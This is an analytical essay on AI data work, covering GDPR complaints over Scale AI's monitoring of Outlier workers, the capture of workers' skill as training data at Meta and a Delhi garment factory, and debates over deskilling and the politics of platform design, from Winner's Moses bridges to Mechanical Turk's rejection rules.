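On 27 October 2026, the Vienna privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one Outlier worker, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). The group sent two to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which normally lets a company with a European headquarters deal mainly with one regulator. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no such headquarters, so each country's regulator can examine its own case and they might reach different conclusions.

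The complaint about trackers alleges that companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook received internet addresses, identifiers and details of the pages workers visited. EU law generally requires consent before a site stores or reads information on someone's device, unless the site needs it to provide the service. Task pages can work without identifying workers to an advertising network. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at the group, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" The browser logs can establish that the requests took place, but the regulators will also need Scale's records of which workers consented and what they consented to.

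Published counts of the trackers differ. *Surveillance at Scale* identified 16, while Reuters reported that the complaints mention as many as 19. EconoTimes lists seven in one Dutch worker's log from 22 May 2026, associated with Fullstory, Sprig, LinkedIn, Posthog, Segment, Run.app and Google. These totals probably count different things. A log captures only what loaded for one person on one day, while "as many as" suggests a maximum across several workers. The total also depends on whether an analyst counts companies, products or web addresses. Run.app, for example, belongs to Google, which rents it to other companies to run their software, so it could count as part of Google, as another company's tracker or as no tracker. The legal case does not depend on the total, because even one advertising tracker without valid consent could break the law.

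Face checks fall under stricter rules because the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Scale AI cites its legitimate interest in reducing fraud as the basis for its identity checks. A company can rely on legitimate interest for ordinary personal data if its need outweighs the harm to the person, but this is not enough for biometric data. Scale may also ask for explicit consent during the check. If it does, regulators would have to decide whether workers give that consent freely when refusing could mean losing the work.

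The complaint about access is the simplest to test, because emails and support records should show whether Scale replied. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and allege they got no answer. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond, or up to three in complicated cases. Even a request made on the last day of May was almost five months old by the time of the complaints.

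Scale rejected the allegations on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it disclosed its practices and required consent, and that it used the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. It also said that it did not sell workers' personal data or use it to train its customers' models. That denial did not cover using the work itself for training.

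This account of consent does not match Scale's notice on screen monitoring. As Popular AI points out, Scale relies in that notice on legitimate interest, not consent, under the GDPR. A worker who refuses the tool can stay on Outlier and do unmonitored projects but cannot do paid work on the monitored one. Scale may have meant "consent" in the everyday sense of clicking a button. If so, its statement to Reuters does not settle whether its need for a picture every minute outweighs a worker's interest in keeping other tabs private.

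No regulator had ruled by 3 November 2026. For the most serious violations, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Based on its 2025 revenue, Scale could face a fine of nearly $40 million. Le Bonniec notes that the Italian regulator fined the delivery company Glovo under privacy law in 2021 over similar game-like incentives. The EU's Platform Work Directive separately regulates automated management.

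Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, an article on a legal blog, describes an EU proposal to define personal data from the point of view of the company holding it. If the proposal became law, a code that identifies a worker to Scale might not count as personal data for an analytics firm that can't tell whose code it is. This could weaken complaints about some trackers, but probably not about face scans that a company matches with a passport.

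### Control, fraud or ordinary analytics

A data company may monitor workers to get more effort from them, particularly when it pays by the hour, as Heiland saw on Upwork. Scale's screen tool fits this explanation because it records time as well as images.

Fraud gives platforms another reason to monitor workers. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in European accounts for AI training, including an advertisement with a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. A buyer in a poorer country can use such an account to reach projects meant for Europeans, so a client may pay for a German lawyer and get someone else. Workers may also submit answers written by a chatbot, which are of little use to a client that wants human judgement. This was already a concern on Mechanical Turk by 2023. A platform that ignored these problems could lose its clients, and honest workers would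 then lose their projects.

The trackers on Outlier's site may be there to measure advertising rather than to supervise workers. Companies use code from LinkedIn, TikTok and Facebook to find out whether an advertisement brought someone to a site. Outlier recruits through social media, so its marketing staff have an obvious use for this code on the sign-up page. They may have carelessly put it on every page, including the ones where people work, though that would not make the tracking lawful.

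Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Control of effort | Records of pauses or speed change the pay or task offers of people whom nobody suspects of cheating |
| Protection against fraud | Checks increase after a warning sign, such as a log-in from a new country, and decrease once the worker passes |
| Analytics left running | The same code runs on pages for the general public, and managers of data work never open the recordings |

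Nearly all of this evidence is inside Scale. Regulators can demand it, whereas researchers have to infer what they can from a browser.

Based on public information, no single explanation covers all the monitoring. Fraud prevention best explains the face checks, and marketing best explains the code from TikTok and LinkedIn. Halving someone's pay after 20 minutes is a way to control effort, though it may have other purposes too. The screen tool is probably meant both to catch cheating and to check that people on hourly pay are working. Fullstory's purpose is the hardest to determine, because websites commonly use it for analytics but its recordings are also detailed enough to supervise someone.

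A platform can later use a record for something other than its original purpose. UNI Europa warns that the growing flow of data at work threatens the principle that companies should use personal data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Scale AI says it may use automatically collected information, a category that covers cookies and similar trackers, to suggest tasks. It does not say that session recordings affect those suggestions, but a worker would have no way of noticing if they began to.

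Even genuine fraud prevention gives a platform power over honest people. If software wrongly flags a worker for sharing an account, the worker loses the same pay as someone who did share one. Preventing fraud justifies checking accounts, but not withholding pay without showing the worker the evidence and letting them answer it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because explaining exactly how the platform detects shared accounts would help people to share them, but the platform could still tell a worker which log-in looked suspicious.

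Many ordinary remote workers also face several layers of monitoring, so Le Bonniec overstates the difference by saying in noyb's announcement that people would find such surveillance unacceptable in any other form of employment in the EU. But self-employed data workers usually lack an employee's protection if they lose the job because of a software error.

### Surveillance capitalism and its limits

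The best-known theory of corporate data collection comes from the American social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that companies such as Google and Facebook record far more about people than they need to run their services. She calls the extra data "behavioural surplus". The companies use software to turn this data into predictions of what people will do, which they sell, mainly to advertisers. Because a prediction is more valuable when it comes true, the companies also learn to nudge people towards the predicted behaviour.

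Zuboff's theory describes the advertising trackers on Outlier quite well. An advertising network that knows someone spends every evening on the site can guess that the person needs money and may respond to an advertisement for a loan or another job. The worker is then in the same position as any other internet user. The theory also helps to explain why so many websites carry such trackers, including those that do not sell advertising themselves.

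Labour scholars find Zuboff's theory less useful for the rest of the chain. She says that surveillance capitalism feeds on every part of human experience, whereas Marx described capital as living off labour. Her main examples concern users, whom Google does not pay or tell what to do, while Outlier pays its workers and gives them instructions. It records them to decide whether they followed those instructions, what they should earn and whether they should get another task. Scale makes its money by selling the results of their work to AI developers, so predictions about what workers will buy are at most a sideline.

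Platforms use a worker's accuracy score to predict how well that worker will do the next task. They act on the prediction themselves, by offering or withholding work, and don't need to sell it. Labour process theory explains this use of the score better than a theory about selling predictions does.

The two theories also suggest different remedies. An internet user can usually block tracking and keep reading the page, but an Outlier worker who blocks the screen tool loses the paid project. Stronger consent rules would therefore help the user more than the worker, who may agree to almost anything when they need the money. The worker also needs limits on what the platform can demand and a way to contest its decisions.

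An earlier book by Zuboff, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), fits data work better. Zuboff visited mills and offices where new computer systems recorded each step of a job, and found that managers could use the records to watch people without being there. She also argued that workers could use the same information to understand the whole process and take on more responsibility, if managers shared it with them. Outlier's workers generate a record of this kind every time they log in, and four of them say they could not get a copy.

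## How workers' skill is turned into training data

A company can use a record of how someone works both to check on that person and to train software to do the same job. Critics see this as the latest stage in a long history of employers building workers' knowledge into machines.

### From Babbage's engine to neural networks

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables and divided the work among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and 60 to 80 people with little training did the additions and subtractions.

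A table of squares shows why addition was enough. The first four squares are 1, 4, 9 and 16. The gaps between them are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 more than the last. To find the next square, the worker adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. Someone who has never heard of a square can extend the table this way. In the 1820s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a machine, the Difference Engine, to do the third group's job.

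Babbage also concluded that once managers have divided a job into simple operations, a machine can take those operations over. Dividing the job also lets an employer work out what each part costs and pay for expensive skill only where it is needed, which is the saving behind Braverman's account of deskilling. The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli builds *The Eye of the Master* (2023), a social history of AI, on these two principles. In an excerpt published by e-flux, Pasquinelli explains that Marx reversed the industrialists' view by arguing that the division of labour under the wage system drove the development of machines, rather than the other way round. Marx had also read the utopian socialist William Thompson, who, according to *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, argued in 1824 that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers once machines had separated it from them.

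In *Beyond the schism*, Pasquinelli argues that inventors arrive at machines more by capturing how people already divide up their work than by applying science from above. He calls this the labour theory of automation. In a review, *Matteo Pasquinelli’s The Eye of the Master*, Levant (2023) reports that Pasquinelli extends the theory to neural networks, arguing that their developers set out to automate the "labour of perception" and not to model the brain. That historical claim is too strong, because Frank Rosenblatt, who developed an early neural network called the perceptron, presented it in 1958 as a model of the brain. The theory fits current AI better, because developers now train their systems on people's labels, answers and rankings.

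Hall, in *30-Second Book Review No.3*, complains that Pasquinelli settles the politics of AI in advance by starting from a 19th-century theory. Pasquinelli has since broadened the account. *Theories of Automation* (Pasquinelli, 2024) also covers theories that trace automation to social conflict, and quotes Marx's remark that machinery is "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes". *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2026) tries to combine the labour theory with others, including theories of value, which explain the economics of automation but usually not the design of the machine.

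If the labour theory is right, companies should want records of how people work even when they have no use for the work itself. Jones (2021) argued in *Work Without the Worker* that Mechanical Turk's real purpose was to supply Amazon with data on how people did tasks. The evidence for this was weak. Amazon's terms let it use the content and results of tasks to improve its machine-learning products, but the clause Jones quotes does not mention workers' behaviour. Amazon has since closed the site, which would have been less likely if the data had been so valuable. More recent cases provide better evidence.

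### Experts, office staff and tailors

Experts write lists of criteria for an ideal answer, which data companies call rubrics. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing one to designing the bar exam. When a lawyer writes the answer itself, the legal advice in it is used only to train or test a model. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for The Verge, describes teams of professionals who invented a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts for an imaginary company so that other workers could test a model on them.

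According to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, Outlier offers clinicians up to $120 an hour. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) gives a more typical range of $20 to $200, citing the American television programme 60 Minutes. These experts know they are producing training data, and they can turn a project down.

Meta gave its office staff less choice. In April 2026 it began recording American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with periodic screenshots, across hundreds of websites including Google, GitHub and Slack. It wanted the data to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. A developer can train a model to predict from a screenshot what the person did next. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta told staff that its models were good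 at coding but still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Employees could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to a memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

When an employee asked about opting out, Meta's chief technology officer replied that this was not possible on a work laptop. Two days after the recording began, Meta announced that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people. Some employees feared that the recordings would train their replacements. That is very unlikely for the people who left in May, because Meta had been collecting data for only a month, but Meta said it wanted agents to do most of the work eventually.

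More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to half an hour, and they could also request a permanent exclusion, according to Hale's *'We have heard your concerns'* (2026). Meta suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* says the exposed tables included private conversations and information about performance. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. By September it had not restarted the programme, and it said taking part would be optional if it did. It has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

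Companies can also collect records of work that people have already done. RTÉ reports that OpenAI, through a data company called Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past and current jobs. A contractor can refuse, but colleagues who helped write a report may never find out that it has become training data.

Yadav (2026), in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements*, reports that a garment factory outside Delhi fixed a small camera to each tailor's head. Personnel staff said the footage would show clients the quality of the work, bring in orders and lead to raises. Some tailors suspected that the footage was for AI, so they opened the cameras and played the memory cards on their phones. They found three-minute clips of their hands and everything they had said.

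Robots can weld and spray paint, but they struggle with soft, shifting material such as cloth, so footage of skilled hands is useful to companies that build robots. The clips include the tailors' conversations, which a client would not need to check the quality of a shirt. This supports the tailors' suspicion, but the clips alone do not show who received them.

| Whose work | What the company collects | What the worker gets | Who can refuse |
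|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on training platforms | Questions, ideal answers and rubrics | Typically $20 to $200 an hour | The expert |
| Meta's American office staff | Clicks, keystrokes and screenshots | Their usual salary | At first nobody; from June 2026, staff could pause it briefly or ask for an exclusion |
| Contractors recruited through Handshake AI | Files from past and current jobs | Pay from the project | The contractor, but not the colleagues who worked on the files |
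| Tailors near Delhi | Video of their hands and recordings of their voices | A promise of raises if orders increased | Unclear |

The experts have more bargaining power partly because a company cannot get a good rubric from someone who does not want to write one, so data companies have to pay them for it. Meta and the factory, by contrast, could record work they were already paying for. A tailor can hardly sew a shirt without showing the camera how to do it, so an employer can try to get the recording without paying extra.

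### Does well-paid expert work disprove deskilling?

A doctor who earns $120 an hour writing diagnostic questions does not fit Braverman's account of deskilling, because the work takes judgement and the doctor decides what counts as a good answer.

Defenders of the deskilling thesis reply that the AI company needs to buy an expert's skill only once. Suppose a lawyer spends 200 hours, at $100 an hour, writing questions and rubrics about leases, and the resulting model reviews a million leases. The lawyer's $20,000 comes to two cents per lease. Paying lawyers to spend half an hour on each lease would cost $50 million. The AI company must also pay for computing and other people's data, so its actual saving is smaller, but the lawyer earns nothing from the later reviews. Jones points out that several companies can also use the same data at once, because one company's use does not leave less for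 the others.

The lawyer's position resembles that of the skilled workers whose methods Taylor's engineers studied. Those workers could be well paid during the study, while the workers who later had to follow the prescribed method lost control of their work. The lawyer's high hourly rate therefore cannot disprove deskilling in the legal profession, so the thesis needs another test. If companies are buying a skill once, they should end projects when the model has caught up and pay less for similar tasks over time. Demand for the experts' skill should also fall afterwards.

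Some projects end because the model has learned to do the task. Dzieza interviewed a linguist who had a year of steady work writing questions that a model could not answer. Late in 2025, the model began finding the right papers on even obscure theories and Indigenous languages. The linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week and now struggled to complete one. The project ended, and five months later the linguist still had no new work. In a passage that Longreads reproduces, Dzieza writes that a gig lasts only until machines can "successfully mimic it". The linguist's rubrics may have contributed little to the model's improvement, however, since better search or other training data could also explain it. Many projects also end because an AI lab decides it needs different data or finds another supplier.

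Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Mercor ended a Meta project that paid workers $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos, then invited them to do the same job for $16. A retail specialist's time limit for a difficult task fell from eight hours to three and a half. But the video project required little expertise, and the large number of applicants could explain both changes. Qin and Cheon note that Marx called such a surplus of job-seekers an "industrial reserve army". It could push pay down even if models learned nothing from the workers. Testing the thesis properly would require several years of pay data for the same kind of task, which nobody has published.

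The evidence on later demand is weaker still. A graphic designer told Dzieza that 85% of her work had disappeared within a year, and she blamed AI. But she lost that work before she joined Mercor, so data from her tasks there cannot have been the cause. The economist Daron Acemoglu told 60 Minutes, in an exchange quoted by Token Runner, that AI training employs few people "relative to the number of people who will be replaced". Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, called the change in human work a natural evolution. Acemoglu's comparison is plausible, but it is a forecast, and the number of people AI will replace is disputed.

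So far the evidence supports a narrower claim than Braverman's. AI companies buy certain skills in batches and stop when more examples no longer improve the model. This makes expert data work insecure, but it does not show that lawyers or doctors as a group have become less skilled. A lawyer who hands routine leases to a model may spend more time on difficult negotiations, or may check the model's work for lower pay.

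### Whether better models need fewer people

AI developers already do without human graders for some tasks. A model can attempt a programming problem many times while a computer tests each attempt, and training then reinforces the successful attempts. When no such test exists, a second model can grade the answers against a rubric written by an expert. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) showed that labels from a model guided by written principles could replace human labels for harmful answers. Models can also write practice questions.

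These methods could reduce the amount of data work even as AI companies grow, and Mercor already plans to rely more on simulated software. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors, telling them it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions".

The same email said that xAI would hire more specialist tutors, which supports the opposing view that the work moves to harder tasks. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a version of Rojas's AFP investigation, quotes Casilli as saying that AI developers will need human-verified data "for as long as it's based on automated learning". It also reports that more capable models need people with more specialised knowledge to judge their answers. Outlier was offering $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay and programming in Spanish.

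Automatic tests have already removed the need for fresh human judgements in parts of programming, so Casilli's prediction is too broad if it means that every new model needs such judgements for every task. But people were still doing a great deal of checking in 2026. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models.

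Spending on people is also rising. At two thirds of revenue, Mercor's pay to contractors came to about $410 million in the first half of 2026. Its direct costs for all of 2025, including contractors' pay, were about $263 million. Some of this growth may have been taken from competitors, but revenue at Scale and Surge also grew in 2025.

Higher spending does not always mean more hours of work. A budget of $1,000 buys 500 hours of image labelling at $2 an hour, but only ten hours of a lawyer's time at $100 an hour. If AI labs moved their money from labelling to legal work, total pay could rise while most of the workers lost their jobs.

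Better models can make expert data more expensive. Suppose a lab wants questions that its model gets wrong, and it pays an expert $100 an hour to write them. Each question takes 15 minutes, so it costs $25. If the model fails on 20% of the questions, the expert must write five, on average, to find one failure, which costs $125. If it fails on 2%, the expert must write 50, which costs $1,250. The lab may therefore spend more on experts as its model improves, then stop when the remaining failures are no longer worth the price.

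New fields could keep total demand growing for some time. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts public AI tests that current models have not yet mastered. Only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task covered by at least five test questions. These included five of the seven legal occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor profits from filling such gaps, and a missing test does not prove that models need human help with a job, because models may already do it well or a company may have a private test.

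Foody told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor planned to expand its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". An increase of two orders of magnitude from 30,000 people would mean three million contractors, which is ambitious but imaginable, while an increase of four would mean 300 million, far more than the American workforce.

Even if demand keeps growing, the people who lose work may not get the new jobs. A Venezuelan who labels street scenes cannot switch to grading medical diagnoses once a model can recognise pedestrians. The linguist had an advanced degree and a year's experience of data work, but when the project ended, the new listings were for medical experts, personnel managers and teachers.

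## The claim that platform design is political

On a platform, a data worker can do only what the software allows. The task page lets workers submit an answer, but it may offer no way to dispute a rejection or add a missing label. Critics argue that the people who design such pages settle questions of power that workers and employers might otherwise settle by bargaining or in court. The best-known version of this argument predates online work, and its examples include bridges, the mechanical tomato harvester and the atom bomb.

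### Winner's two claims

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. Using this definition, he makes two separate claims about technical objects.

The more modest claim is that a design can settle a dispute between groups. In the mid-1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them, so he no longer needed the skilled moulders who had organised a union there. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

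The stronger claim is that some technologies need a particular kind of authority to work at all. Winner takes an early version from Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1872 that a cotton mill would need strict discipline even if the workers owned it, because the steam engine sets the pace for everyone. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any government. Other technologies suit a particular arrangement of authority without requiring it. Solar panels fit well with local self-government, but a large central company can run them too.

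The two claims have different consequences for reform. Amazon could have built the same marketplace with different rules if crowdwork resembles McCormick's foundry. If it resembled the bomb, workers could gain power only if companies stopped using crowdwork. Winner adds that one system can have features of both kinds, and that designers have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit make their choices hard to reverse.

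### The bridges that may not have kept anyone out

Winner's most famous example is the roughly 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, left as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by bus, away from his new park at Jones Beach.

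*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) disputes most of this story. American parkways already banned buses and lorries, with apparently only one exception, so higher bridges would not have let buses through. People could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads, and raising the bridges would have been expensive. The evidence for Moses's motive comes from two interviews that Caro conducted decades later, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other with a planner who had measured a couple of bridges and drawn his own conclusion.

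The ban on buses is a serious objection, because a low bridge has little effect on vehicles that the law already keeps off the road. But the ban does not clear Moses, because Shapiro said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses, and Moses would have had a reason to do this if he feared that a later government might lift the ban. Joerges relies partly on letters from engineers and a researcher of scenic roads. The motive remains unproven, and the bridges by themselves probably excluded very few people while the ban lasted.

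Joerges also concludes more generally that buildings and devices get their power from authorisation, meaning the rules about who may use them, and only rarely from their shape. This is a useful warning for critics of platforms, since a company's terms of service may matter more than its web pages. But software can enforce a rule through its design. If an interface has no appeal button, a worker cannot use it to appeal, whereas a driver can still ignore a sign that bans buses and risk a fine.

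Winner's modest claim does not depend on Moses's motive. Architects and engineers had long designed buildings, pavements and buses that disabled people could not use, which Winner attributes to neglect rather than malice. He also describes a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of a ton of tomatoes by $5 to $7, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two critics who studied the case found no sign that the developers had wanted to concentrate the industry. Coeckelbergh, in *The Public Thing*, accepts Joerges's correction but still holds that objects can have political consequences, whether or not anyone intended them.

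### Two ways to automate a lathe

The history of machine tools offers better evidence than the bridges, because engineers built two rival designs at about the same time. A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal into parts. Skilled machinists had guided these tools with cranks and levers, and controlling the speed let them slow down when managers tried to cut piece rates. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) traces what happened when engineers tried to automate these tools.

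General Electric and a few smaller companies developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The machine then made identical parts by playing back the tape, so its instructions still came from the machinist's skill.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed numerical control for the US Air Force. A programmer in an office turned the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the cutting tool's path, broke the path into hundreds or thousands of instructions, and coded them onto a tape. The machine followed the tape, and the person beside it mostly loaded metal and watched for errors.

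Large manufacturers chose numerical control. Noble interviewed people who had worked on both systems, and several gave control as a reason. Someone at a record-playback demonstration asked for a machine "that will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer at General Electric explained that record-playback left the speed and output with the machinist, while numerical control gave them to management, and asked why management shouldn't have them.

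Noble concedes that there were also technical reasons to choose numerical control. The air force wanted complex aircraft parts that record-playback could not make, and numerical control was expected to save more on templates and other equipment. But the air force also spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959 and paid to put more than 100 machines into its contractors' factories, so the outcome does not show which system would have won in an ordinary market. For simpler parts, record-playback was just as accurate and needed no programmers. A 1968 British study found six machines with this system, and their operators had kept their pay scale and control of the whole job.

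At a factory in Connecticut, operators lost control partly because of a decision that managers made after installing the machines. Noble asked two managers there why the operators could not write the simpler programs. The managers said that operators would not understand the programming language. Noble pointed out that operators already read the coded tape to catch mistakes, and one manager then admitted that they did not want operators to do the programming.

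Other companies decided differently. In an exchange of letters about Noble's later book, B. Kuttner, president of a Michigan company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that aerospace had under 10% of the installed machines, and that numerical control had raised skill in the small workshops that used most of them. Kuttner had a commercial interest in the technology, but his doubt about how far the aerospace story applies elsewhere is reasonable. In the same exchange, James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, praised its history but was much less convinced by its suggestion that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

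### Three questions to ask of a design

Noble's case suggests testing any claim that a design is political by asking whether another workable design was available at the time, who chose between them, and who was made worse off by the choice.

| Design | Workable alternative | Who chose | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low parkway bridges | Higher bridges, though buses could not have used them while the ban lasted | Moses | Bus passengers, mainly because of the ban |
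| Numerical control | Record-playback, for simpler parts | The air force and managers of large firms | Machinists, and small firms that could not afford the new system |
| Tomato harvester | Picking by hand, at $5 to $7 more per ton | University researchers, and the growers who bought the machine | Farmworkers and small growers |

The test requires a workable alternative because, without one, a critic is objecting to the technology itself. It also requires that the people harmed by a design did not choose it, because if they did, they may have preferred it. The test leaves out motive, which is hard to prove and makes little difference to a farmworker who has lost a job. Deciding whether an alternative is "workable" takes judgement, because it nearly always costs somebody more, and a critic needs to estimate how much more.

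### Mechanical Turk's rules in software

In *Turkopticon*, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman (2013) argue that Mechanical Turk's design put requesters' needs ahead of workers'. They had worked with people on the site since 2008, as researchers and as activists building software for them. They interviewed four requesters, talked to many others, and posted a paid task asking workers to propose a "Bill of Rights", which 67 workers answered. Irani and Silberman say they started out biased against the site, and a question about rights invites complaints, so the answers are better evidence of which problems existed than of how common they were.

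Amazon let requesters hire people through code. A requester made a web form with instructions, set a price, and filtered workers by country, test results and approval rating. A program could then post thousands of tasks and feed the answers into another program. Bezos presented the service in 2006 as "human-as-a-service", by analogy with software that companies rent over the internet.

Hiring through code does not in itself disadvantage workers. Interviewing someone for a five-cent task would cost far more than the task, so choosing each worker individually was impractical for small jobs. Workers could also start earning without an interview. Hiring through code does not require the site's other rules either, since a program that posts tasks could also receive a worker's objection.

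Requesters saw each worker as a string of letters and digits. Irani and Silberman argue that hiding people behind forms and code helps requesters see themselves as builders of technology rather than employers, and so worry less about working conditions. They did not measure this effect, though the requesters they quote talk about workers in this way. ID numbers also help workers, because requesters cannot reject someone over a name they cannot see. Amazon could have kept the numbers and still given workers a right of appeal.

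The right to reject work without paying for it is much harder to defend. Amazon's terms gave requesters full rights over everything workers submitted, including rejected work. Suppose a requester orders 10,000 labels at five cents each and dishonestly rejects 1,000 of them. The requester saves $50 and can still use all 10,000. A worker who suspects this has no legal claim to stop it.

In the survey, 35 of the 67 workers said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. Hara and colleagues later found that requesters rejected only 0.6% of tasks whose outcome was known. Both findings can be true, because the workers in the later study had done about 1,400 tasks each on average, and at that rate someone with that many tasks would have eight or nine rejections. A rule can therefore affect almost every regular worker even when requesters seldom use it. Neither figure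 shows how many of the rejections were unfair.

Amazon had other options. It could have banned requesters from using rejected work, although the ban would have been hard to enforce once they had seen the answers. It would have done better to charge requesters for every task and use the money from rejected ones to pay another worker to redo them. Careless workers would still have earned nothing, but requesters would no longer have saved money by rejecting good work. Honest requesters would have lost a little by paying for some bad answers as well as for the replacements.

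Workers could write to a requester about a rejection, but Amazon did not make requesters reply. Several requesters told Irani and Silberman that they could not afford to, because workers outnumbered them by a thousand to one. Dahn Tamir, who bought work on a large scale, said that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had. If an employee who earns $30 an hour spends two minutes on a complaint about a five-cent task, the reply costs $1, as much as 20 tasks.

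This defence works only for complaints that someone handles one at a time. Rick, who ran a crowdsourcing company, told the researchers that his team treated workers' messages as a sign of how well its software judged answers. If one way of marking answers produced many complaints, the team would consider changing it, but they rarely changed past decisions. By then they knew which rule was at fault. They could have used software to find everyone whose work had been rejected under that rule and pay them all at once, without writing any emails.

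When Irani and Silberman wrote, Amazon's site rated workers but gave them no ratings of requesters, although the company knew how often each requester rejected work and how quickly each one paid. Irani and Silberman had shown that a two-way system was workable by building one as a browser add-on, with far less money than Amazon.

Amazon chose this arrangement, which benefited requesters and caused workers to lose wages and access to tasks. Irani and Silberman argue that Amazon had little reason to put workers first because it earned money from the volume of tasks and had more workers than it needed. Prominent requesters and an unnamed source close to Amazon confirmed this explanation to them. As with the tomato harvester, a designer who meant no harm could have produced the same result by listening mainly to paying customers.

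The two researchers had hoped Amazon would add protections for workers, but reported in 2013 that it had not. The rules on rejection were still in place in 2018, when Heiland encountered them.

Mechanical Turk could also have been designed with minimum pay. Prolific, a rival marketplace, makes its clients pay a minimum hourly rate. A platform can apply such a rule to piece rates by timing the work. If the minimum is $9 an hour, or 15 cents a minute, and the median worker needs three minutes, the task must pay at least 45 cents. Half the workers will take longer and earn less than $9 an hour, so the rule is weaker than a legal minimum wage. Prolific's survival shows that a marketplace for small online tasks can set a minimum and stay in business, but not that every client on Mechanical Turk would have paid more. Those with the least valuable tasks might have left.

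### When the client's categories become the right answer

A platform's design includes its instructions as well as its buttons and scores. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied the instructions on three platforms used in Venezuela and at an outsourcing firm in Argentina. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people: 41 data workers, six managers and eight people at companies that order data. They also watched people work and did some tasks themselves. They gave all four companies false names.

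Gonzalo, who worked for a platform called Workerhub in the paper, had to decide whether social media posts were hateful, using a definition and some examples from the client. Many such tasks on Workerhub based their definition on the groups that American law protects from discrimination, and often allowed only two labels, "hate speech" or "none". Gonzalo found that real posts were less clear than the examples. He said, for instance, that the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful but a Latin American reader would.

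Suppose Gonzalo labels that sentence as hateful. He can choose only from the client's labels and cannot add one or suggest a change. Software then compares his answer with an existing answer or with what most other workers chose. If the client's answer is "none", his accuracy score falls. A low score can lead to a ban, and a banned worker can lose money already earned, because the platforms pay out only when a balance reaches a minimum of $5 to $12. One Workerhub user therefore wrote a guide in Spanish to a similar task, with tips on avoiding a ban.

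This process can make workers appear to agree when they don't. If 60 of 100 workers think a sentence is hateful and the client does not, all 100 may answer "none" after a few penalties and a look at the guide. The finished dataset then records a unanimous judgement, and a developer who uses it cannot tell that most of the workers thought the sentence was hateful. A model trained on the data will learn the client's view as though all the workers shared it.

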